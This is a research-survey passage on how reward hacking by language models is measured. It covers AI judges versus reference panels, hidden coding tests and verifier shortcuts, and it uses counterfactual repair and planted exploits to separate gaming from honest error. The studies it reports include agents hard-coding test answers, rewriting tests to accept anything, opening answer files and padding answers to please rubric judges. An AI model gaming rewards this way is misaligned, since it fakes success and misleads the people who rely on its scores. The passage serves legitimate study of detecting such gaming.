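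In each subject, the researchers trained one policy against a weak, cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another against a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The panel used the same rubrics as the judges but never gave rewards.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. The weak judge did only slightly better than a judge that rejected everything would have done. Such a judge would have agreed with the panel about 75% of the time in medicine and 70% in science, because by the panel's count the untrained policy met only about 25% of the medical rubrics and 30% of the science rubrics.

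To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate, which they computed every 25 training steps on 300 test questions per subject. It covers only newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met now but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria.

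If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two panel models reject doesn't count as a mistake, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound. The rate is in effect a wrong-among-passes rate for new passes only.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
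| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training against the weak judge, the panel rejected most of the new credit the policy was earning. Two larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training reward continued to rise. Only the period after step 250 matches the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition, where the proxy rises and the true reward falls.

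The policy trained against the weak judge showed a similar reversal on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained against the strong judge finished at 0.316. An AI model outside the panel did the grading.

The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly, so it can rise even when the policy isn't exploiting the judge more often. Suppose the judge newly credits 15 criteria correctly and 10 wrongly, for a rate of 40%. If the policy later makes less real progress, and the judge credits only 5 criteria correctly but still 10 wrongly, the rate rises to 67%. The rate is therefore best read together with the panel's score.

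Mahmoud and colleagues also used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the shares of the three causes were similar for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have learned to produce more of the kinds of answers that the judges already wrongly credited, rather than new kinds.

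The panel is expensive to run, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that doesn't need it. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the policy learns what the rubric requires. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging or moved apart partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward gave no such warning.

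This result is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues that prompts, outputs and rewards alone can't reveal gaming, because the warning sign also uses the fact that the untrained model could satisfy 75% of the medical criteria when it could read them. If a model misinterpreted the rubric in the same way as the judge, the method would probably miss the problem.

### How well the panel replaces people

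The panel in these experiments takes the place of human labels, and no people graded the trained policies' answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel's members on a separate set of answers, written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for which medical and science experts had marked each criterion as pass or fail. This set had about 3,200 labels in each subject.

They report the match as macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, pass and fail, F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the true cases it finds:

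F1 = 2 × correct verdicts / (2 × correct verdicts + false alarms + misses).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two values, here on a scale to 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say the panel's scores are within the range of agreement that earlier work found between human graders. But macro-F1 can look acceptable even when a grader makes serious errors. For example, the proxy in the first section's table of 100 answers has a macro-F1 of 76, although it accepts half of the wrong answers.

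The strong training judge matches the experts about as well as the panel members do, so the expert labels give little reason to assume that the whole panel is right each time it rejects one of that judge's new credits, as it does for 15% to 28% of them. The rise under the weak judge is better supported, because that judge matched the experts less well and the HealthBench score fell too. However, the experts labeled answers from models that were not trained against these judges, so their labels don't show whether the panel is equally reliable on answers that a policy has learned to write for a judge.

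Agreement within a panel can't settle this either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges looked for signs of gaming in machine-learning projects and agreed on 93.6% of runs. Each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases, though the researchers had chosen difficult ones. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, but the human label differed from theirs in five of the 23. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may share blind spots with the training judges.

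### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this by comparing answers from the trained policy and the original (base) model. Three panel models judged the answers once using the rubric and once for general quality without it.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical policy trained against the strong judge over the base model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, it preferred the base model on 78.4%.

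| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The policy met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, while its score on the others fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these are correlations and that they did not test whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) explores repairing defects in rubrics before training starts.

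The trained policy's overall rating without the rubric fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, where penalties carry 22.5% of the rubric weight, compared with 1.02 points on the original medical questions. This fits the explanation, though the questions also differ in other ways.

Whether this policy got better or worse therefore depends on the choice of reference. The verdict without the rubric may not be the true one, because the judges in that comparison were told to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness and relevance separately, all of which counts against long answers. A patient who wants a thorough explanation might give more weight to completeness. Physicians' ratings of the same pairs would show how much of the decline matters to experts, but this comparison used only AI judges.

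### Other ways to measure gaming of a judge

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge with a stronger AI judge, but uses simpler measures. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the policy's answers to questions unlike those in training. The paper reports the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. This share includes mistakes that were present before training, which the exploitation rate is meant to exclude. The paper warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

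Researchers decide by convention how strong a judge must be to serve as a reference. Mahmoud and colleagues found GPT-OSS-120B imperfect when they used it as a training judge, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it as the reference. In that paper, policies trained against very small judges earned high rewards from those judges, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually declined. The decline was steeper when the small judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. Such a large decline is hard to attribute to a quirk of the reference judge, but a smaller one would be harder to interpret. A policy may also learn to fool the reference judge.

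Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a fault into the reward themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary AI judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The gap between the reward and the ordinary judge's score then comes entirely from the bonus, so the researchers know which fault produced it.

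The researchers tested four such biases on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. Gaming did not appear in the other two runs, possibly because the rewarded feature was so rare in those tasks that the policy seldom produced it by chance. A fault in a judge may therefore go unexploited for a whole training run. But the method measures only the fault that the researchers added, and any gaming of the ordinary judge's own weaknesses would count as real improvement.

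## How is gaming measured when a program gives the reward?

When a program gives the reward, the reference is usually a set of hidden tests, which researchers run once the policy has finished. These tests take few resources to run. They also nearly always return the same result on the same code, which avoids the disagreements between graders that complicate the other two comparisons.

Suppose the name-sorting task from the first section has two visible tests. One uses Mia and Ben, and the other uses Zoe, Ali and Kim. The policy submits this:

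```python
def sort_names(names):
    if names == ["Mia", "Ben"]:
        return ["Ben", "Mia"]
    if names == ["Zoe", "Ali", "Kim"]:
        return ["Ali", "Kim", "Zoe"]
    return []
```

The function does no sorting, but it passes both visible tests because it stores their answers. Of the four hidden tests, it fails the three that use other names and passes the one that uses an empty list. That pass is luck, because the right answer for an empty list is an empty list. The function's visible pass rate is 100% and its hidden pass rate is 25%, a gap of 75 points. A function that really sorts would pass all six tests.

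### What hidden tests must satisfy

A gap is evidence of gaming only if an honest solution would have passed both sets of tests, so the hidden tests must not add requirements. If a sorting task doesn't mention capital letters, a hidden test that requires "ben" to come before "Mia" is unfair, because many ordinary sorting functions put capitals first. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes hidden tests with unstated requirements in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

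There must also be a known solution that passes both the visible and the hidden tests. This proves that the tests don't contradict each other, but they could still be unfair, because whoever wrote the solution may have known what the hidden tests required. A solution from someone who had seen only the description and the visible tests would be stronger evidence that the tests are fair.

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to meet both conditions, and each of its 30 tasks comes with a reference solution. It is less clear whether the hidden tests only combine features that the visible tests cover. In the task of building a C compiler, the visible tests cover individual features of the language, such as arithmetic and pointers, while 61 of the 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid code, such as a program that defines the same variable twice. These 61 tests arguably add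 no requirement, since a C compiler ought to reject invalid code, but they do more than combine visible features.

Zhao and colleagues tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written under human supervision for another project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all of the gap came from accepting invalid code. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could equally be an oversight, since the compiler's developers had tested it only on valid programs. Also, about half of the hidden tests came from the public test suite that those developers had used, so they weren't hidden for this compiler.

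### How large the gaps are

The tasks in SpecBench range from writing a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to writing an operating system kernel. The reference solutions for these two tasks have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests of single features and 93 hidden tests, most of which combine features.

Zhao and colleagues used existing coding agents and did not train any models. The agents wrote programs, ran the visible tests and revised their work, while a search procedure chose which version to develop further. This repeated revision and selection created the pressure towards a high proxy score.

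The compiler made of memorised test inputs shows how selection can favour gaming. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler in favour of the table, which had the higher visible score.

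Most failures were less blatant. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each feature had separate code. The code for grouping rows, for instance, couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added.

Gaps tend to be larger on tasks with longer reference solutions. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues say the gap grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the text they give 27 points and specify that this is the growth of the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The average gap also rises, but the growth at the 90th percentile is a poor guide to any particular task. Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Programming language may contribute too, since most of the smallest tasks use Python and nearly all of the largest use C.

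None of the three search procedures that the researchers tried was reliably safer than the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. Codex had its largest gap with a procedure that always kept the version with the best visible score. OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with several models, had its largest gap with a tree search that explored several branches.

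Models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had larger gaps. Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the larger gaps may reflect worse software rather than more gaming. Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Weaker models differed mainly in writing more programs whose features worked separately but not together.

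Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that better visible tests help when an agent can build the combined features but has had no incentive to, and can backfire when the features are too hard for it.

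A program can have a gap of zero because it doesn't work at all, as happened with some agents' C compilers. The median gap on that task was 55 points.

Rewards for faster code need a different kind of hidden test. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The visible score improved without the hidden one in 73.8% of attempts on kernels and 46.8% of attempts on a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems. The researchers label all of these attempts as hacking. But a kernel may account for only 1% of training time, and then even a large, genuine improvement to it could make no measurable difference to the hidden score.

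### Reading the code as well

To find out what hidden tests miss, researchers can also read the code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit any of these files. The researchers used three methods to detect gaming:

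1. They hid 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to a maximum of 10, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.
2. They flagged any change to the test files, including deletion.
3. They asked AI judges to read the problem and the final solution, and to say whether the solution was a genuine attempt, gaming or a heuristic. A heuristic here is a partial method that works on many of the tests but doesn't solve the general problem.

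A person then reviewed the flagged solutions.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright gaming was rare. Codex hard-coded answers in one solution and Claude Code in three, and Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once. Claude Code also submitted 30 heuristic solutions. On the other nine problems, where the tests were faulty or rejected valid answers, the three agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 attempts.

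Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests added little to the AI judges. On the sound problems, hidden tests flagged nine solutions. Two were gaming, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The best judges identified every confirmed case on these problems without a false alarm. This result may overstate their accuracy, because the reviewers read few of the solutions that nothing had flagged, so a case that every method missed would probably not be counted as a miss.

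Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor spread of test cases in the original collection. One heuristic in the study solved small inputs properly and returned 0 for large ones. If 0 is the right answer for nearly all the large inputs in a collection, hiding a random 30% of the cases won't expose the shortcut.

Hidden tests also miss failed attempts at gaming. Some of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions stored only a few of the answers and failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues count these as gaming because they want to know how often agents try it.

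Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, leave failed attempts out. They trained small models on a number game that allowed cheating, then gave them ordinary programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests per problem. An AI monitor then read each solution alongside the visible and hidden tests, and flagged it if it copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer designed to pass them. The researchers report

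cheating rate = flagged solutions that pass the visible tests / all solutions that pass the visible tests.

Khalifa and colleagues argue that a solution that fails the visible tests has neither solved the problem nor exploited the reward, so it provides no evidence about gaming. Counting such solutions in the denominator would also make weak models look honest. If a model passes the visible tests on only 10 of 100 problems and cheats on 5 of those, its cheating rate is 50%, but dividing by all 100 problems would give 5%. A model that failed the visible tests on every problem would score 0%, without any evidence that it resists cheating.

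Khalifa and colleagues' rate resembles the wrong-among-passes rate but leaves out honest errors. One LeetCode solution passed the visible tests but handled overlapping time intervals wrongly. They treat this as an ordinary bug because the code made a real attempt at the general problem. They do count a HumanEval solution with the same structure as the sorting function above, which returned stored answers for two visible tests and 0 for everything else.

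On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. On the harder LeetCode problems, the highest rate for any model was 14%.

These rates depend on the monitor, whose agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81. Khalifa and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.7 and raw agreement of about 75% for several models on HumanEval. With yes-or-no labels, 75% agreement allows a kappa of at most about 0.53, so either the labels had more than two categories or some of the figures are wrong. The exact rates are uncertain, but even considerable error in the monitor would not explain a rise from 4% to 41%.

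### Tasks with an exact check

Cheating in the number game can be measured without a monitor. In one round, the model has to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, using each number once. It receives a solution file and a test file and returns both, so it can alter either. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test. A separate program determines the true reward by checking the arithmetic against the original numbers and target. The model can earn the proxy reward without the true one only by tampering with a file, so honest mistakes don't count towards the cheating rate.

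Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on the game, and only two learned to cheat. Others learned to cheat after first imitating about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test to accept anything. A smaller model that had not seen the examples cheated on 61% of problems by changing the target. In the round above, it replaced 57 with 175, a number it could reach.

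Gaming can also occur when the policy has no access to the checker. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts the rule if it gets every label right. A model can satisfy this checker by listing the answers ("train0 is eastbound") without finding any rule.

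To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues checked every answer on the original puzzle and then on a copy that renamed each train and car but kept their colours and other features. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. This also exposed lists disguised as rules, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1".

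They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty. The results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles were:

| Model | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0 |
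| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 Nano and GPT-4o were almost equally bad at finding rules, but only Nano took shortcuts, so inability alone doesn't explain the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training with verifiable rewards, and none of the models they believe lacked such training took a shortcut. That evidence is suggestive at best, because OpenAI's training methods aren't public and Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts despite having had this training.

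Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a smaller Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one using the original checker and the other using the renamed puzzles. With the original checker, the scores on the two checks separated about halfway through and ended roughly 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renamed puzzles, the scores stayed together throughout. Only the checker differed between the runs, so the weaker checker must have caused the shortcuts.

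### What each design would miss

Each of these designs would catch the sorting function with stored answers, as long as its inputs included other names or, for the puzzles, renamed objects. The designs differ in whether they would catch less obvious gaming.

SpecBench's hidden tests check only what a program does, so they would miss a shortcut that happens to give the right results when features combine. They would also miss gaming that doesn't affect correctness. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that on GSO, a benchmark for making code faster, 18% of attempts were exploits that still passed the correctness tests.

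The AI judges in EvilGenie could catch some of these exploits by reading the code, but they were judging short contest solutions. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger programs, and note that other researchers have had less success using AI judges on them. A judge that does well on contest solutions may miss an exploit in a compiler with thousands of lines.

The monitor that Khalifa and colleagues used on ordinary programming problems checks for copied values and fixed answers. It could miss heuristics like those Claude Code wrote, which do some real computation and fail only on certain inputs. The exact check in their number game would catch any tampering, but tampering is the only way to cheat in that game.

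Renaming the trains exposes only answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to be short as well as having a red car, the rule "short trains go east" passes with both the original and the new names, even if the puzzle's author had red cars in mind. Testing on new trains would expose both this mistake and an answer that just lists names, but it wouldn't show which was an honest error and which was a shortcut. Hidden tests in programming have the same limitation. They can detect more kinds of failure than a check designed for one exploit, but the resulting gap includes more ordinary mistakes.

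## How much of a gap is gaming and how much is honest error?

A policy can have a large gap without gaming anything. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses a small office task to show how equal gaps can have different causes. An AI agent has to check customers' orders against delivery records, enter the quantity delivered for each order and cite the records that prove it. The agent sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked as complete. The score is faulty because the agent can mark an order complete without checking it and can remove orders from the list.

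Kezendirane scripted three episodes with the same six orders. Each ends with a perfect score, although only three of the six orders have correct entries.

| What the agent did | Proxy | True progress | Gap | Proxy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders from real records, but got two quantities wrong and left out evidence for another order | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Checked three orders, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
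| Checked three orders and removed the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from a method called counterfactual repair. A program replays the agent's recorded actions, undoes any manipulation in the final result and recalculates the score. If the agent removed three orders, the program puts them back, and the score drops from 3 out of 3 to 3 out of 6. If the agent marked unchecked orders as complete, the program clears those marks, and the score drops from 6 out of 6 to 3 out of 6. The careless agent cited real evidence for every order, so the program has nothing to undo and the score stays at 1.0.

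The same calculation can split a single gap into two parts:

gap = (proxy − repaired proxy) + (repaired proxy − true progress).

The difference between the proxy score and the repaired score is the effect of the manipulation, and the difference between the repaired score and true progress is whatever error remains. For example, an agent might remove two of the six orders from its list and enter the other four, but get one quantity wrong. Its proxy score is 1.0. Its repaired score, which restores the list to six orders, is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, and its true progress is 0.5. Of the 50-point gap, about 33 points come from shortening the list and 17 from the mistake.

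Kezendirane also labelled 60 unscripted episodes in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted the task. Twenty-nine were honest failures with a positive gap, and only 12 were successful exploits. Treating every positive gap as gaming would therefore have been wrong most of the time. But the model completed only 2 of 10 tasks in a separate check of its ability, so a stronger agent might produce a very different mix.

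Honest errors can also make the gap negative. An even smaller model had 162 honest failures, and in 160 of them it did correct work but did not mark it complete, so its score was lower than its true progress. In an average over many episodes, negative gaps like these could offset the positive gaps from exploits and hide them.

Counterfactual repair works only for exploits that somebody has thought of, and any other exploit would be mistaken for an honest failure. An agent can also raise its score by adding and completing orders that nobody asked for. Neither of the two repairs reverses this, so Kezendirane had to write a separate one.

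The labels also can't show whether the model took a deliberate shortcut or was confused about what "complete" means. This is a serious problem for judging the model's honesty, but it matters less for measuring a reward, because training reinforces whatever earned the score, whether or not the model understood what it was doing.

### The dispute over SpecBench's gap

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap on SpecBench as gaming. They argue that the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification will pass both the visible and the hidden tests. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones therefore doesn't meet the specification, and its visible score overstates its quality.

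That conclusion follows if the hidden tests are fair, but it doesn't show that the agent gamed the tests. An agent may also write a non-compliant program because it can't write a better one. Kezendirane makes this objection, pointing out that Zhao and colleagues themselves report that deliberate exploits are rare and that most failures come from features that don't work together.

Kezendirane goes slightly too far in saying that these failures account for most of the gap. Zhao and colleagues sorted programs by type of failure but did not add up the points each type contributed. The compiler made of memorised answers had a gap of 97 points and the database whose features didn't combine had a gap of 65, while a program that overlooks one unusual case might have a gap of only a few points. Deliberate exploits could therefore account for a larger share of the total gap than their share of the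 programs.

The larger gaps of weaker models could reflect either gaming or honest error. Zhao and colleagues infer from them that weaker models rely more on brittle code written for one feature at a time. A weak programmer might write such code for lack of skill, but models might also cheat more on tasks they find too hard. The weaker models' extra failures were mainly programs with disconnected features, which suggests lack of skill more than cheating.

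A failure can count as gaming even if it isn't deliberate. An agent might be able to build a connected system but never do so because separate features already earn full marks. One way to check is to repair the visible tests and see whether the agent writes a better program. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to one database task, the gap fell by 26 points, which suggests that this part of it depended on the fault in the original tests. Those points may not all be due to gaming, because the new tests also showed the agent which combinations to work on.

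The human-supervised compiler in SpecBench had a gap of 14.5 points, even though its developers had never used SpecBench's visible tests as a target and so can't have gamed them. Zhao and colleagues say the test suite the developers did use had a similar blind spot. That explains the failures, but it also shows that a gap of this size can appear without any optimisation against the visible tests.

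### When the false-pass rate rises without gaming

The false-pass rate has a different problem, which is that it can rise just because a policy gets better. In an invented example, a policy answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. The judge catches nearly all of the 20 obvious errors but misses most of the 20 subtle ones. The policy then learns to correctly answer 10 of the questions where it had made obvious errors, and nothing else changes.

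| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20, of which 2 accepted | 10, of which 1 accepted |
| Subtle errors | 20, of which 14 accepted | 20, of which 14 accepted |
| All errors | 40, of which 16 accepted | 30, of which 15 accepted |
| False-pass rate | 40% | 50% |
| Gap, if the judge accepts every correct answer | 16 points | 15 points |

The judge still accepts 10% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. The rate rises because the policy has stopped making many of the obvious errors, which the judge usually rejects. The gap, however, falls by a point.

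Wen and colleagues guarded against this by computing the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the example, those are the 30 questions the model still gets wrong at the end. The judge accepted 15 of its answers to them before training and 15 afterwards, so the rate stays at 50% instead of rising.

But the policy can give a different wrong answer to the same question. If its errors on the 10 remaining questions with obvious errors became subtle, the judge would accept about 7 of those answers instead of 1, and the rate would rise from 50% to 70%, even on the restricted set of questions. This can happen honestly, as when a programmer fixes a crash but leaves a rarer bug.

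Wen and colleagues' programming examples include both possibilities. In one, only the trained model's program fooled its evaluator, but the trained model may have made some real progress, because its program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the original model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed fewer tests than the original's (32.6% compared with 58.1%), so progress can't explain why its evaluator approved it while a different evaluator spotted the fault in the original's. Comparing only programs that pass a similar share of the full suite would show how much of the overall rise remains.

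The restriction works better for QuALITY, where each question has only two answers. A model that was wrong both times must have chosen the same wrong answer, so only its argument can have changed. The rise of about 24 points therefore reflects more convincing arguments, apart from chance differences between evaluators. Some of the rise may come from ordinary improvement in writing. A model that stops contradicting itself will explain its right answers better and make its wrong answers harder to reject.

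The restriction also excludes every question that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, which is where gaming would do the most direct damage. That leaves fewer questions to analyse, and Wen and colleagues based their false-pass rates on about 100 in each setting.

### Planting exploits and recording their use

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building an exploit into a task and recording each time a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) did this with text games such as Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. The model could also browse a simulated file system in which one file contained the answer, and the software recorded a hack if the model opened that file. A bad guess doesn't open a file, so ordinary mistakes aren't counted as hacks.

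In some other games, the researchers planted a bug in the rules. Their version of Tower of Hanoi, for instance, let the player put a large disk on a smaller one, which the game normally forbids. In two-player games, the model could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average across the four kinds of exploit, models used one in 17% of runs, with rates ranging from 4% for tampering with the opponent's input to 35% for the planted bugs. In a separate experiment, most models used exploits more often as the games became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. This complicates the dispute over SpecBench because, if difficult tasks encourage gaming, a weak model may have a larger gap both from writing worse software and from cheating more.

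The bug figures probably include some accidents. Three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B) never opened an answer file but triggered a bug in 28% to 40% of runs. A model might put a large disk on a small one by mistake, and the software would record a hack. Checking whether the model had first read the game's source code, which was also in the file system, would help separate accidents from deliberate hacks.

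Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident, or that a model might open a file out of curiosity, but they still think most hacks are deliberate. In some of the recorded reasoning, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, and in repeated games of Wordle, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again. However, the Wordle cheating involved the answer file, so it can't show that models triggered the bugs on purpose. The instructions in the main comparison also didn't forbid opening other files. In another experiment, where the instructions explicitly banned hacking, models hacked less often but didn't stop.

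A stricter design makes honest success impossible, so any pass is evidence of gaming. ImpossibleBench, which *Truthgate* (2026) uses for its experiments, alters programming tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass the tests. Leading models often passed anyway, for example by editing the tests or changing how the program compares two values.

Both designs measure how readily a model takes an opportunity the researchers provided. They don't show how much of the gap on an ordinary task comes from gaming, because an ordinary task has other faults, some of which may be harder to find.

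### Training a second policy on the reference

Another method is to train a second copy of the model in the same way, but with rewards from the reference. Exploiting the proxy earns this copy no extra reward, so the difference between the copies shows what the faulty reward contributed. Wen and colleagues ran such a control in their study with human evaluators, rewarding the model for correctness.

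The difference between the copies can have causes other than gaming. In one experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a policy fell behind its control without padding its explanations, because its reward had reached the maximum and no longer provided a training signal.

The control can also differ from an honest policy in ways unrelated to gaming. On QuALITY, Wen and colleagues rewarded the control for choosing the right answer, regardless of its argument. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as a rejection. An honest policy that had also learned to explain itself clearly would probably have won more approval, including for some of its wrong answers. The comparison may therefore overstate how much of the extra approval came from gaming. The programming task avoids this problem because the program is the whole output.

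### Reading what the model did

The remaining method is to read the output or, better, the full record of the agent's actions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses such records to decide whether an agent earned its pass. Honest error can't explain one case it describes, in which an agent downloaded the exact test file from a public website, asked for its "verbatim" contents and then used the expected values in its own work.

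For other undeserved passes, the records didn't show that the agent had deliberately exploited a weakness in the grading. The paper treats these as problems with the checker or the task description and doesn't count them as reward hacking. This separate category lets researchers report that a checker failed without claiming that the agent gamed it.

Reading the solutions can considerably change the estimate of how much is gaming. In EvilGenie, most of the solutions that hidden tests flagged on sound problems turned out not to be gaming. But a finished program contains less evidence than a record of how the agent wrote it. A table of memorised answers is easy to recognise, whereas a missing check for an empty list looks the same whether the agent forgot it or skipped it because no visible test required it.

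### Which methods work for each kind of reward

All four methods can be used when a program gives the reward. Some are harder to use when an AI judge gives it, and most work only in special cases when people give it.

| Method | People | AI judge | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the manipulation and score again | Only for parts that can be removed cleanly, and each version needs new evaluators | Same limit, but scoring edited versions is cheap | Yes, for known exploits |
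| Plant an exploit | Mainly with simulated users | Yes, by adding a known fault to the judge | Yes |
| Train a second policy on the reference | Only where the right answers are already known | Usually with a stronger judge in place of people | Yes, if some tests remain hidden from both policies |
| Read the outputs | Yes, but readers may fall for the same tricks | Yes | Yes, preferably with a record of the agent's actions |

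Human approval is the hardest case because there is no obvious way to undo persuasive wording. A program can restore a shortened list of orders because the task defines which orders belong on it, but no equivalent rule defines how confident or fluent an argument should be.

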